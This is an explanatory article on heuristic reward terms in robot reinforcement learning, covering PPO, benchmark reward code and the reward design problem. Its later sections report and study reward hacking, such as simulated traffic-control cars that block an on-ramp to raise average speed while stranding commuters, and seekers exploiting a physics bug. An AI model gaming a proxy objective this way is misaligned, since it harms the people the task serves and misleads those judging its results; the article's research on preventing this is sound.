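# Heuristic rewards in robot learning and how they can distort the task

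## Task rewards, heuristic rewards and how robots learn from them

A heuristic reward is a hand-written formula that scores a robot's behaviour from moment to moment during training, to guide it towards a task that it would hardly ever complete by chance. Engineers use such formulas in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The formula is a substitute for what the engineers care about, such as whether the robot reached its destination or opened the drawer, so a robot can score well on the formula while doing the task badly. Much of the research on heuristic rewards is about how to keep the guidance without distorting the task.

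### States, actions, policies and returns

A robot arm might, for example, have to pull open a cabinet drawer. At each time step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which here includes the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and how far the drawer has slid out. The robot's controller, called its policy $\pi$, uses the state to select an action $a_t$, which is a command to the motors. The action and the physics of the arm and drawer then determine the next state. Policies on real robots may repeat this 10 to 50 times a second, so a ten-second attempt can involve several hundred actions. The policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions rather than a single action, and during training this randomness makes the arm try different movements.

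After each action comes a reward, a single number. The task reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ measures success at the task itself. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, use a simulated version of the cabinet task in which $r$ is 1 at every step at which the drawer stands open by more than 0.39 on the simulator's scale, and 0 at every other step. A policy's overall score on the task is the expected discounted total of these rewards, the task objective $J$:

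$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for an average over all the attempts the policy might produce, since both its choices and the physics can vary between attempts. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so $J$ is higher for a policy that opens the drawer sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, a policy that keeps the drawer open from step 100 onwards scores $0.99^{100}/(1-0.99)$, or about 36.6. One that needs 200 steps to open it scores about 13.4, and one that never opens it scores 0.

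Training on $r$ alone yields the task-only policy, $\pi_J$. This is the policy that a training run reaches with $J$ as the objective, and it may be far from the policy with the highest possible $J$.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The cabinet's task reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step. An untrained policy moves the joints more or less at random. To receive any reward, it would ordinarily have to bring the gripper to the handle, orient it correctly, place one finger above the handle and one below, and then pull until the drawer passes the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that random motion completes each of these four stages one time in a hundred, given that it completed the one before. Then one attempt in 100 million receives a reward. All the others score zero, even those in which the gripper nearly reached the handle, so the scores don't distinguish closer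 attempts from worse ones.

A term for the distance from hand to handle supplies that hint. In the cabinet code that Lee and colleagues reprint, a gripper at distance $d$ from the handle earns

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+d^2}\right)^2$$

at each step, multiplied by a fixed weight, and the term doubles once $d$ is 0.02 or less. Leaving the weight aside, that comes to 0.25 at a distance of 1, to 0.64 at 0.5 and to 0.98 at 0.1. A random twitch that carries the hand from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the term from 0.64 to 0.74. The very first batch of attempts therefore contains differences to learn from, long before any drawer has moved.

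A reward like this, which gives informative feedback at most steps, is dense. The distance term is one ingredient of the cabinet's heuristic reward $h(s_t, a_t)$, whose full formula has several more terms for gripping, pulling and moving economically. The heuristic objective $H$ has the same form as $J$, with $h$ in place of $r$:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,h(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, h(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, h(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

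Training on $h$ alone yields the heuristic policy, $\pi_H$. Its score on the task matters more than its score on $H$. A heuristic is meant to achieve $J(\pi_H) > J(\pi_J)$, but the definitions don't guarantee this. For example, a hand that hovers at the handle forever collects the full distance term but never opens the drawer. This is a small instance of distortion, which occurs when the heuristic reward ranks one policy above another that does the task better.

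Some task rewards, though, give feedback at nearly every step. For simulated robots that have to walk or fly, Lee and colleagues use progress towards a destination, or closeness to it, as the task reward. Engineers add heuristic terms in these tasks too, but the case for a heuristic is clearest when the task reward only records success or failure, as it does for the cabinet.

### How a policy learns from its rewards

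The usual training algorithm in robotics work with heuristic rewards is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. It is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy network directly, making actions with good consequences more probable. The measure of "good" is the advantage. Let $v^{\pi}(s)$ be the return that the policy collects on average from state $s$ onwards, and $q^{\pi}(s,a)$ the return if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. The advantage of the action is the difference, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = q^{\pi}(s,a) - v^{\pi}(s)$. The roboticist Yonghyeon Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes, derives the direction in which the parameters should move:

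$$\nabla_{\theta} J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Each action the policy tried becomes more likely if it did better than the policy's average from that state, and less likely if it did worse. Subtracting $v^{\pi}$ leaves the gradient unchanged on average but can greatly reduce its noise. For example, an arm that starts near the handle will score well whatever it does next, so its next movement should get no credit for that score. Nobody knows $v^{\pi}$ exactly, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. The simplest estimate of an advantage is then $r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$, the reward just received plus the discounted predicted value of the new state, minus the predicted value of the old one. To train on the heuristic instead, the engineer only has to replace $r$ with $h$.

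A gradient computed from one batch of attempts is reliable only near the policy that produced the batch. PPO handles this with the ratio $w$ between the new policy's probability for an action and the old policy's. For each action, it maximises the smaller of $wA$ and $\mathrm{clip}(w, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A$, where $A$ is the action's advantage and the clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective any further. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not forbid them, and Lee warns against reading it as a hard limit or a guarantee of safety.

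These formulas show why sparse rewards make learning difficult. If no attempt in a batch opened the drawer, every return in the batch is zero. A critic that has seen only such batches learns to predict zero everywhere, so the advantages and the gradient are zero too. An occasional success is of limited help because the measured success rate is still noisy. If the policy succeeds with a small probability $p$ and the batch holds $M$ attempts, the relative error in that rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{Mp}$. For a policy that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 10,000 gives an error about as large as the success rate itself.

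PPO also needs a great deal of data, because it makes only a few passes over each batch before discarding it and collecting a new one with the updated policy. Collecting that much data on a physical arm would be slow and expensive, but simulation makes it practical. In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) describe an NVIDIA simulator that runs both the physics and the policy's training on a graphics processor, so data don't have to pass through the computer's main processor. They report training speeds two to three orders of magnitude higher than those of the conventional arrangement, in which the physics runs on the main processor. The simulator can run many copies of the same scene side by side, which *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) calls critical for reinforcement learning, and every copy of the cabinet adds its attempts to the same batch. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes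 a later NVIDIA framework for robot learning that also runs on graphics processors.

Simulation also makes heuristic rewards easy to compute. The simulator has the exact position of the handle at every step, which a real robot would have to estimate from camera images. Only training uses the reward, so the finished policy does not need the exact position if it can act on the robot's own sensor readings.

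Even large amounts of simulated data may not make heuristics unnecessary. At the illustrative odds of one success in 100 million attempts, a thousandfold speed-up still yields only one success in the time that 100,000 attempts used to take. Lee and colleagues compared task-only policies with heuristic policies on 29 simulated tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 from a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. They trained each kind of policy five times per task from different random starting points and scored both kinds on $J$. The task-only policies generally did worse. The heuristics were the benchmarks' own, on which experts had spent considerable effort, so the result is not evidence that a hastily written formula would help as much.

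### The reward design problem

A policy trained to maximise something other than $J$ can achieve a higher $J$ than $\pi_J$, which was trained to maximise $J$ itself. This is possible because $\pi_J$ comes from a finite run of an imperfect algorithm, so it may not be the best policy for the task. The reward used in training then seems more like a tool for reaching the goal than a statement of it, and one can ask which reward works best.

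Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put this reward design problem in general form. They had animals in mind, which evolution "scores" by reproductive success but which learn from hunger, thirst and curiosity. Their formulation begins with a learning agent $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of reward functions that it could learn from, and a distribution $\mathcal{E}$ of environments in which it may find itself. A fitness function $F$ gives a score to the agent's whole history of learning and acting. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

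$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{\tilde r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\left[F(\text{history of } A \text{ in } E \text{ when it learns from } \tilde r)\right]$$

Fitness and reward are separate objects here. The agent learns only from $\tilde r$, and $F$ serves only to judge the outcome.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. The agent's fitness goes up by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and let the agent learn from each for 75,000 steps.

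The obvious choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very poorly. The best reward in the search gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. It therefore penalised thirst when the agent was hungry, although the fitness function ignores thirst. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one did the same. Like the distance term in the cabinet task, this penalty marks progress towards an outcome that the agent would otherwise reach too rarely to learn from.

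A second experiment shows a wider gap between reward and fitness. The food sits in two boxes, and the agent has to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escapes. In one version no food appears for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so the agent cannot gain any fitness in that half of its life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes. An agent that learned from it practised opening boxes during the first half, and when food arrived it immediately began to eat at a nearly constant rate. Under the best fitness-based reward, the agent had to learn from scratch, starting at step 10,000, that boxes were worth opening.

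Applying this to robots requires one adjustment. A robotics engineer usually cares about the final policy, not how the simulated arm performed during training, so the natural fitness is the $J$ of the final policy. The problem is then to choose the reward $\tilde r$ whose trained policy $\pi_{\tilde r}$ has the highest $J(\pi_{\tilde r})$. The task reward $r$ is one of the candidates, so the best reward can do no worse than $r$ and may do much better. Training on a reward other than the task reward is therefore not in itself a mistake.

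The best choice of reward also depends on the learner. Sorg (2011) makes this explicit in the subtitle of the dissertation *The Optimal Reward Problem*, which refers to designing rewards for "bounded agents". A learner with unlimited experience and a flawless algorithm could learn from the task reward alone, but one with limited experience may need a heuristic reward at every step. A heuristic reward that suits one algorithm may not suit another.

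None of this shows that any particular heuristic is good. Singh and colleagues found theirs by searching exhaustively through small sets of candidates in toy worlds, whereas each candidate for a robot requires a full training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the engineer's choice as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but may bias the objective and rewards that fit the task but are too sparse to learn from efficiently. A similar trade-off appeared in the grid world, where fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04 and only a fairly narrow range of penalties around that value beat the rewards that ignored thirst. Some of the other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but made that state so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

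## What benchmark reward functions contain and why they are engineered

The grid-world agent learned from a table of four numbers. The rewards that come with robot simulators are short programs that engineers write by hand, with anywhere from three to more than twenty terms. Lee and colleagues print the reward code for all nine of their Isaac Gym tasks and mark the part they count as the task reward, which shows what the engineers added to it.

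### A walking robot

Ant is a simulated robot with four legs and eight motors that has to travel to a target. Its task reward $r$ is the progress it made towards the target in the last time step. The heuristic reward adds six terms to that progress:

$$h = r + 0.5 + u + g - c_1\sum_i a_i^2 - c_2\sum_i |a_i\,\dot q_i| - c_3\,n$$

The constant 0.5 is a reward for staying up. An attempt ends when the Ant's body drops below a set height, and on that step a fixed "death cost" replaces the whole reward. An untrained Ant makes hardly any progress but is still penalized for its motor commands. If those penalties totaled 0.3 per step, for example, every step without the constant would lose reward, and the Ant could do best by falling over at once unless the death cost were large. With the constant, every step gains 0.2.

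The Ant receives the full posture bonus $u$ while its body tilts less than about 22 degrees from upright, and none of it otherwise. The heading bonus $g$ has its full value while the Ant faces within about 37 degrees of the target, shrinks beyond that, and turns negative when the Ant faces away. Turning toward the target can therefore raise the reward before the Ant has moved any closer.

In the three costs, $a_i$ is the command to motor $i$ and $\dot q_i$ is the speed of its joint. The first cost discourages large commands. The second, command times speed, is a rough measure of electrical power. The third counts the joints that the Ant has pushed to the end of their range, but the code only checks for position readings above 0.99. If the readings run from −1 to 1, this check would miss joints at their lower limit. The version for the simulated humanoid checks the absolute value, which would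 catch both limits.

The reward function takes the bonus sizes and cost weights as arguments, so the same code can produce quite different rewards. The reward for staying up, however, is hard-coded as 0.5 for Ant and 2 for the humanoid. The humanoid's reward otherwise has the same kinds of terms as Ant's.

The two helicopter tasks instead multiply the bonuses for staying level and for not spinning by the task reward, which measures closeness to the target as $1/(1+d^2)$ at distance $d$. At a distance of 2, each bonus is worth a fifth of what it is worth at the target.

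### A drawer-opening arm

Ant's task reward already gives feedback at most steps. The cabinet's task reward is 0 until the drawer is open, and the engineers wrote a term for each stage of the movement. The code gives a weight to six of them:

| Term | What it measures | Value before weighting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand distance | Closeness of the gripper to the handle | 0 to 2 | Bring the hand to the handle |
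| Orientation | Alignment of the gripper's forward and upward axes with the drawer's | −1 to 1 | Turn the hand so that it can grip |
| Around the handle | Whether one finger is above the handle and the other below | 0 or 0.5 | Get the handle between the fingers |
| Finger distance | Closeness of both fingers to the handle, once they are on either side of it | At most 0.08 | Close the grip |
| Opening | How far the drawer is out, times 1.5 if the fingers are around the handle | About 0.59 at the success threshold with the fingers in place | Pull |
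| Action penalty | Sum of the squared motor commands, subtracted | 0 upwards | Move economically |

The code then adds fixed bonuses at each step, depending on how far the drawer is open. The arm earns 0.5 when the drawer is open by more than 0.01, another 0.5 past 0.2, and 1 more past 0.39, the threshold for success. The last two bonuses require the fingers to be around the handle. An arm that opens the drawer to that threshold with a proper grip therefore gets 2 per step in bonuses, while one that hooks it open with a knuckle gets 0.5, although the task reward is 1 for both.

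The code also replaces the whole reward for a step with −1 if either finger reaches too far past the handle, even if the drawer is fully open. According to a comment in the code, this is to prevent "bad style".

The cube-stacking task handles success more cleanly. The arm earns an alignment reward only while it is holding the first cube off the table. Once the stack is complete and the gripper has let go, a stacking reward replaces the approach, lifting and alignment rewards.

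### A locomotion reward from 2026

More recent rewards can be longer still. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) train walking policies for up to 50 robot models, from quadrupeds to humanoids, to find better body designs. Their reward has 23 terms. Two of them measure how well the robot does its task, which is to follow a commanded velocity. The larger one is $2\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the error in horizontal velocity, so a robot that misses its command by half a metre per second gets 37 per cent of the term's maximum. Two more terms reward staying alive.

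The other 19 penalize vertical bouncing, tilting, standing too high or too low, straying from a nominal pose, approaching joint limits, torque, power, jerky commands, collisions between the robot's own parts, slipping feet, and several similar faults.

The coefficients run from 0.000005, for joint acceleration, to 40, for exceeding the limits on joint position. They don't show which terms matter most, because the quantities they multiply have different units. Suppose every joint changes speed by 2 radians per second within one control step of 0.02 seconds. The acceleration is then 100 radians per second squared, and the penalty is $0.000005 \times 100^2 = 0.05$. If every joint is 0.1 radians from its nominal pose, the penalty is $20 \times 0.1^2 = 0.2$, which is only four times as large even though the coefficient is four million times as large.

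The terms do not simply add up, either. Write $T$ for the two tracking terms and $P$ for the penalties together with one of the alive rewards. The reward at each step is then

$$\max(T + kP,\; 0) + 0.05\,k$$

where $k$ starts at 0 and rises to 1 as the policy improves. At the start, therefore, the robot learns from tracking alone. The floor at zero, which the Isaac Gym reward for the quadruped Anymal also has, deals with the problem that Ant's 0.5 deals with: a robot with large penalties cannot gain by ending the attempt early. But it also means that once the penalties outweigh the tracking reward, making them worse costs nothing further.

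One example can't show how common such formulas are, but it does show that researchers still write them.

### Exploration, and a proof that heuristics can help

The cabinet reward includes approach and grip terms because random motion would almost never open the drawer. Some algorithms address this problem with an exploration bonus, which rewards the learner for visiting states it has rarely seen and needs no knowledge of the task. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe that much practical work relies on shaped rewards instead of these bonuses, even though theory favours the bonuses. They suggest this is because a general-purpose exploration method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once, which may be far too many, while a heuristic can rule out whole regions in advance.

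They prove a version of this for problems with finitely many states and actions, attempts of a fixed length of $L$ steps, and rewards between 0 and 1. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The heuristic is a rough estimate of it, $\tilde V(s)$, and the proof assumes that for some factor $\beta \ge 1$,

$$V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

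In other words, the heuristic may undervalue a state, but never by more than a factor of $\beta$.

Their algorithm modifies UCBVI, which counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses the counts to estimate where each action leads. UCBVI gives every action a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of its count, calculates the value of each state backwards from the last step, and then takes the action with the highest estimated value. The bonuses make the estimates optimistic, so the learner keeps trying an action until it has evidence that the action is worse than another.

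Gupta and colleagues scale the bonus by the heuristic instead of by $L$, the largest possible return, so that optimism fades sooner. They also cap the estimated value of each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. Because the true value never exceeds the cap, the estimates remain optimistic and the learner does not discard the best policy.

Suppose a robot in a corridor has 20 steps, the goal is five cells to its left, and each step spent at the goal earns 1. Going straight there earns 15. If the robot first steps right, the best it can still earn is 13. Suppose the heuristic is exactly right, but the robot can only trust it to within a factor of $\beta$. With $\beta = 1.1$, the cap on the cell to the right is 14.3, which is less than 15, so the robot can reject that direction after a few tries. With $\beta = 1.5$, the cap is 19.5, and the robot has to explore five cells to the right before the next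 cap, 4.5, falls below the 5 it could still earn by turning back.

The proof bounds the regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ attempts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its leading term is

$$L\,\beta\,\tilde V^{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{left}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $\tilde V^{\max}$ is the heuristic's largest value, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S_{\text{left}}|$ is the number of states that the heuristic cannot rule out. Without the heuristic, all states would count and $L^2$ would replace $L\beta\tilde V^{\max}$. A second term covers the cost of trying bad actions often enough to reject them, and it grows only logarithmically with $T$. By the leading term, the number of attempts needed to bring the average shortfall down to a given level is proportional to the number of remaining states. Ruling out half of a maze halves it.

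Results in simulated mazes were largely similar. The gain over plain UCBVI was large in a double corridor, where half of the space is irrelevant, and much smaller in a single corridor, where every path leads the same way. The cap usually helped more than the scaled bonus, and using both worked best. In an open grid, only very inaccurate heuristics did much harm, but in the corridors, which have few routes to the goal, inaccurate heuristics slowed learning considerably.

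This is good evidence that knowledge of the task can save samples, but it is weaker support for rewards like Ant's. In the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, the heuristic only steers exploration. The reward is still $r$, so the learner can reach the best policy for the task. Engineers usually add their terms to the reward itself, and they don't check that a distance term is within a known factor of $V^*$ at every state. If that condition fails somewhere along the best route, the cap can make the route look worthless.

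### Credit assignment and noise

If the arm does open the drawer once, it then has to work out which of several hundred actions contributed to the success. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes the same difficulty in language models trained on human preferences, where a score typically arrives only after the complete response and doesn't show which words contributed to it.

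The settings that Bohlinger and Peters use for PPO illustrate how hard it can be to learn from a reward that comes only at the end of an attempt. A full attempt lasts up to 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, but each simulated robot contributes only 64 steps to a batch. To estimate an advantage, the algorithm adds up one-step estimates from the current step onward, multiplying the weight by $0.99 \times 0.7 = 0.693$ at each step. An event ten steps (0.2 seconds) later has a weight of only 0.026. A success at the end of the attempt could therefore influence the early actions only through the critic, which would have to learn over many batches that certain early states tend to lead to success. By contrast, a reward for velocity tracking or hand distance arrives at the next step.

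Fast feedback can still reward the wrong actions. Zhang examines robots in which one policy sets intermediate goals and a second earns reward for reducing the straight-line distance to them. A maze rarely has a straight path to the goal, so the second policy can earn reward by pressing towards a wall. Zhang builds a graph of the states the robot has visited and adds a reward based on how they connect. This improved two existing methods in simulated mazes, though training took about twice as long. Straight-line distance would also be a poor heuristic for Gupta and colleagues. It undervalues states on the way round the wall, so $\beta$ has to be large to cover them, and a large $\beta$ rules out very little.

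A third reason for dense terms is that a batch of attempts gives a noisy estimate of a low success rate, and Lee and colleagues argue that heuristic rewards are easier to estimate. This reason weakens as the policy improves. With 4,096 attempts, the relative error in the success rate is above 150 per cent when one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, but about 2 per cent when half of them do. By then, a term added only to reduce noise is of little use. In his lecture notes, Lee suggests tapering distance rewards as the policy learns the final objective, and warns that abrupt changes shift the values the critic is trying to learn.

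These three reasons explain most of the cabinet reward. They explain less of the Ant reward, because Ant's task reward is already dense, and they hardly explain why a robot that can already walk should be penalized for using torque.

### Requirements that the task reward leaves out

The torque penalty is there because engineers want more from a walking robot than following a velocity command. For locomotion, Lee advises balancing tracking against energy use, slipping and unsafe body motion. A policy that tracks perfectly by slamming its joints into their stops scores well on $J$ but may wreck the hardware. Penalties on changes between successive motor commands have a similar purpose, since a simulated motor may follow a jittery signal that a real one cannot.

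Engineers don't have to put all of these requirements in the reward. Electric motors typically deliver less torque at higher speeds, and Lee recommends building this into the simulator, because a policy trained with peak torque at every speed can learn motions that the robot can't perform. A low-pass filter can smooth rapid commands but adds some delay. Even in a realistic simulator, though, a policy can learn to waste energy or move in ways that would wear out the robot's gears, so training still has to discourage both.

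This reason is strongest for robots that someone intends to build or run. Bohlinger and Peters chose a type of locomotion task that transfers to real machines, although they did not test their optimised designs on hardware. Ant has no battery or gears to protect. Its energy cost may still produce calmer movement, but if success is measured by distance travelled, the cost can help only by making learning easier.

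### Comparability between papers

Researchers also have a reason to leave an engineered reward unchanged. Standard benchmarks let them compare algorithms directly on common tasks (Orsula, Geist and colleagues, 2025, *Space Robotics Bench*), and those tasks must share a reward. Isaac Gym's standard PPO baseline trains on the heuristic reward alone, so a team that changes a reward weight can no longer compare its training curves with published ones.

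This argument supports a fixed reward, but a simple reward can be fixed as easily as a complicated one. The argument also has no bearing on the choice of benchmark score. Bohlinger and Peters mainly report improvements in the return on their 23-term reward. They report velocity-tracking error separately, as a measure more relevant to robotics. A higher return could come from better tracking, gentler use of the joints or both, and the total alone doesn't distinguish them.

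### Learning aids and requirements

Engineers add two kinds of term to a reward, learning aids and requirements. A learning aid is useful only because it helps training find a policy that does the task. A requirement describes something the engineers want from the finished robot. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the engineers would accept, without hesitation, a policy that does better on the task reward but worse on the term. If they would, the term is a learning aid.

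In the cabinet reward, the terms for hand distance, orientation and finger position are learning aids, because the robot needs its hand near the handle only in order to open the drawer. The action penalty and the rule against bad style look like requirements. For the robots of Bohlinger and Peters, the terms for torque, power, joint limits and self-collisions are requirements, while the rewards for staying alive are learning aids.

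Some terms could be either a training aid or part of the task. Bohlinger and Peters penalise a foot for spending less than about 0.4 seconds in the air, adjusted for the robot's size. The penalty may be there to stop policies from shuffling early in training, in which case a robot that later finds a faster shuffle should be free to use it. Or it may be there because a shuffling robot would trip on real ground. The formula is the same in both cases, so only the engineers can say which they meant.

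The difference matters for judging distortion. Suppose one Ant travels slightly faster than another but uses twice the energy, and the heuristic reward ranks the slower one higher. Measured by $J$, the heuristic has distorted the task. If energy use is a requirement, the heuristic may have ranked them correctly and $J$ may be incomplete. Let $h_{\text{aid}}$ and $h_{\text{req}}$ be the sums of the two kinds of term, with penalties counted as negative. A reward like Ant's is then

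$$h = r + h_{\text{aid}} + h_{\text{req}}$$

and what the engineers want to maximise is the expected discounted total of $r + h_{\text{req}}$. Training should end up free of the influence of $h_{\text{aid}}$. A method that removed the influence of $h_{\text{req}}$ as well would produce a robot that does the task and ignores the limits on how it may do it, unless the engineers had first moved those limits into the task reward or imposed them separately.

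For Ant, Lee and colleagues count only progress as the task reward and treat every other term as heuristic, so their $J$ does not reward saving energy.

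## How a heuristic reward changes the behaviour that is learned

The two Ants, one faster and one more economical, are a single case of distortion. In general, a heuristic reward distorts a task when there are two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for which

$$H(\pi_1) > H(\pi_2) \quad \text{but} \quad J(\pi_1) < J(\pi_2)$$

The definition depends only on the order of the policies. Doubling every heuristic reward doubles $H$ for every policy, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the order, because policies with longer attempts receive the constant more times.

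### Almost every heuristic misranks some policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot earns a reward only for the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its reward rises from 0 to 1 while the owner's falls from 2 to 1.

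Rewarding the robot for both the attic and the bedroom removes the problem if it always or never cleans a given room. But a policy network outputs probabilities. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The attic robot scores 1 on the robot's reward and 1 on the owner's. The other scores 0.9 and 1.9, so the two rewards again rank the robots differently.

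Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions will disagree about which of some two policies is better unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. An example shows why this holds when a policy can choose at random between two others at the start of an attempt. Suppose the best policy scores 1 on $J$ and 10 on $H$, the worst scores 0 on both, and a third scores 0.6 on $J$ and 5 on $H$. A policy that follows the best one 55 per cent of the time and the worst one otherwise scores 0.55 on $J$ and 5.5 on $H$, so it beats the third policy on $H$ but loses to it on $J$. Avoiding every such disagreement would require $H$ to be exactly ten times $J$ for all policies.

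The theorem also applies to the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the heuristic reward, so considering only those policies doesn't help. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, which robots don't have, but the coin-toss argument doesn't depend on that assumption.

Nearly every reward with learning aids in it therefore distorts its task somewhere, so finding two policies that a heuristic reward ranks in the wrong order is weak evidence against it. Training would never reach many of the misranked policies, and Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so.

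### When misranking becomes reward hacking

In reward hacking, training exploits a distortion, so the robot earns a high reward while doing the task badly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines "badly" as worse than a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind when writing the reward. The definition requires $h$ and $r$ to have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits, which excludes rewards that were never sensible substitutes. It also requires that a policy trained on $h$ score lower on $J$ than the base policy does.

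In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic on a highway. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy, or substitute, is average speed. When the cars drive as people do, the two correlate. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramp, which keeps the highway fast and leaves everyone on the ramp stuck. The same pattern appeared in other environments, as these median true rewards over five training runs show:

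| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

None of these tasks involves controlling a robot's joints, and the definition needs some care when applied to one that does. The base policy has to succeed at least occasionally, because if an untrained arm never opens the drawer, $r$ is always 0 and has no correlation with anything. The threshold also excludes milder harm. If a policy performs far better than the base policy but well below what the robot could achieve, it has not hacked its reward by this definition, although the heuristic may have distorted the result.

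Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a bound that helps explain why a good correlation breaks down. Write $\pi_b$ for the base policy, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_h$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under it, and rescale $J$ and $H$ to averages per step. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{H(\pi)-H(\pi_b)}{\sigma_h} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

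where $\chi^2$ measures how far the states and actions of $\pi$ differ from those of $\pi_b$, and is 0 if they don't differ. With $\rho = 0.9$, a gain of two standard deviations on the heuristic guarantees a gain on the task only while $\chi^2$ is below about 21. A policy that spends all its time in situations that made up 1 per cent of the base policy's time already has a $\chi^2$ of at least 99. It would need a heuristic gain of more than 4.3 standard deviations for the same guarantee. Successful training often takes a robot that far from its early behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty on $\chi^2$ during training, which improved the traffic result to −1,150, twice as good as the base policy.

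### Failures that resemble distortion

A robot can also do badly because training stalled. One way to check is to compute $H$ for a competent policy, such as a hand-coded controller. If that policy scores higher than the trained one, the heuristic ranks the two correctly and the learner failed to find the better behaviour. If it scores lower, the heuristic is at fault because it ranks the worse policy higher.

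A heuristic reward can specify a motion that the robot cannot perform. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to copy a hand-written motion in which it lifts one leg. The motion respected every joint limit, but in the lifted pose the robot's centre of mass lay 0.21 m to the side of its supporting foot, so the robot could not balance. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting state and the exploration. Each changed the quantity it targeted, but none got the trained policy to stand on one leg. The motion itself needed to be corrected by tilting the supporting leg about 20 degrees.

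Simulator bugs can also be confused with flawed rewards. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected solutions. In one case, a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes over the hiders' walls because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground. The seekers were rewarded for finding hiders, and they did find them, so the reward ranked the policies as intended. A robot trained on the task reward alone can exploit a bug like this, so removing a heuristic reward would not fix it. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between flawed rewards and flawed environments is fuzzy. Before the walls were added, the hiders learned to run away forever, and the researchers responded by changing both the play area and the reward.

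Finally, $J$ itself may be incomplete or open to dispute. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients. Taking the viewpoint of a patient with little money, they used the expected cost of treatment as the true reward and a measure of health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues adopted the insulin task but used the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that emphasises the cost of insulin. A policy that keeps the patient safe at high cost therefore does poorly on the true reward in the first paper but well in the second.

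### Rewards for being close, and rewards that repeat

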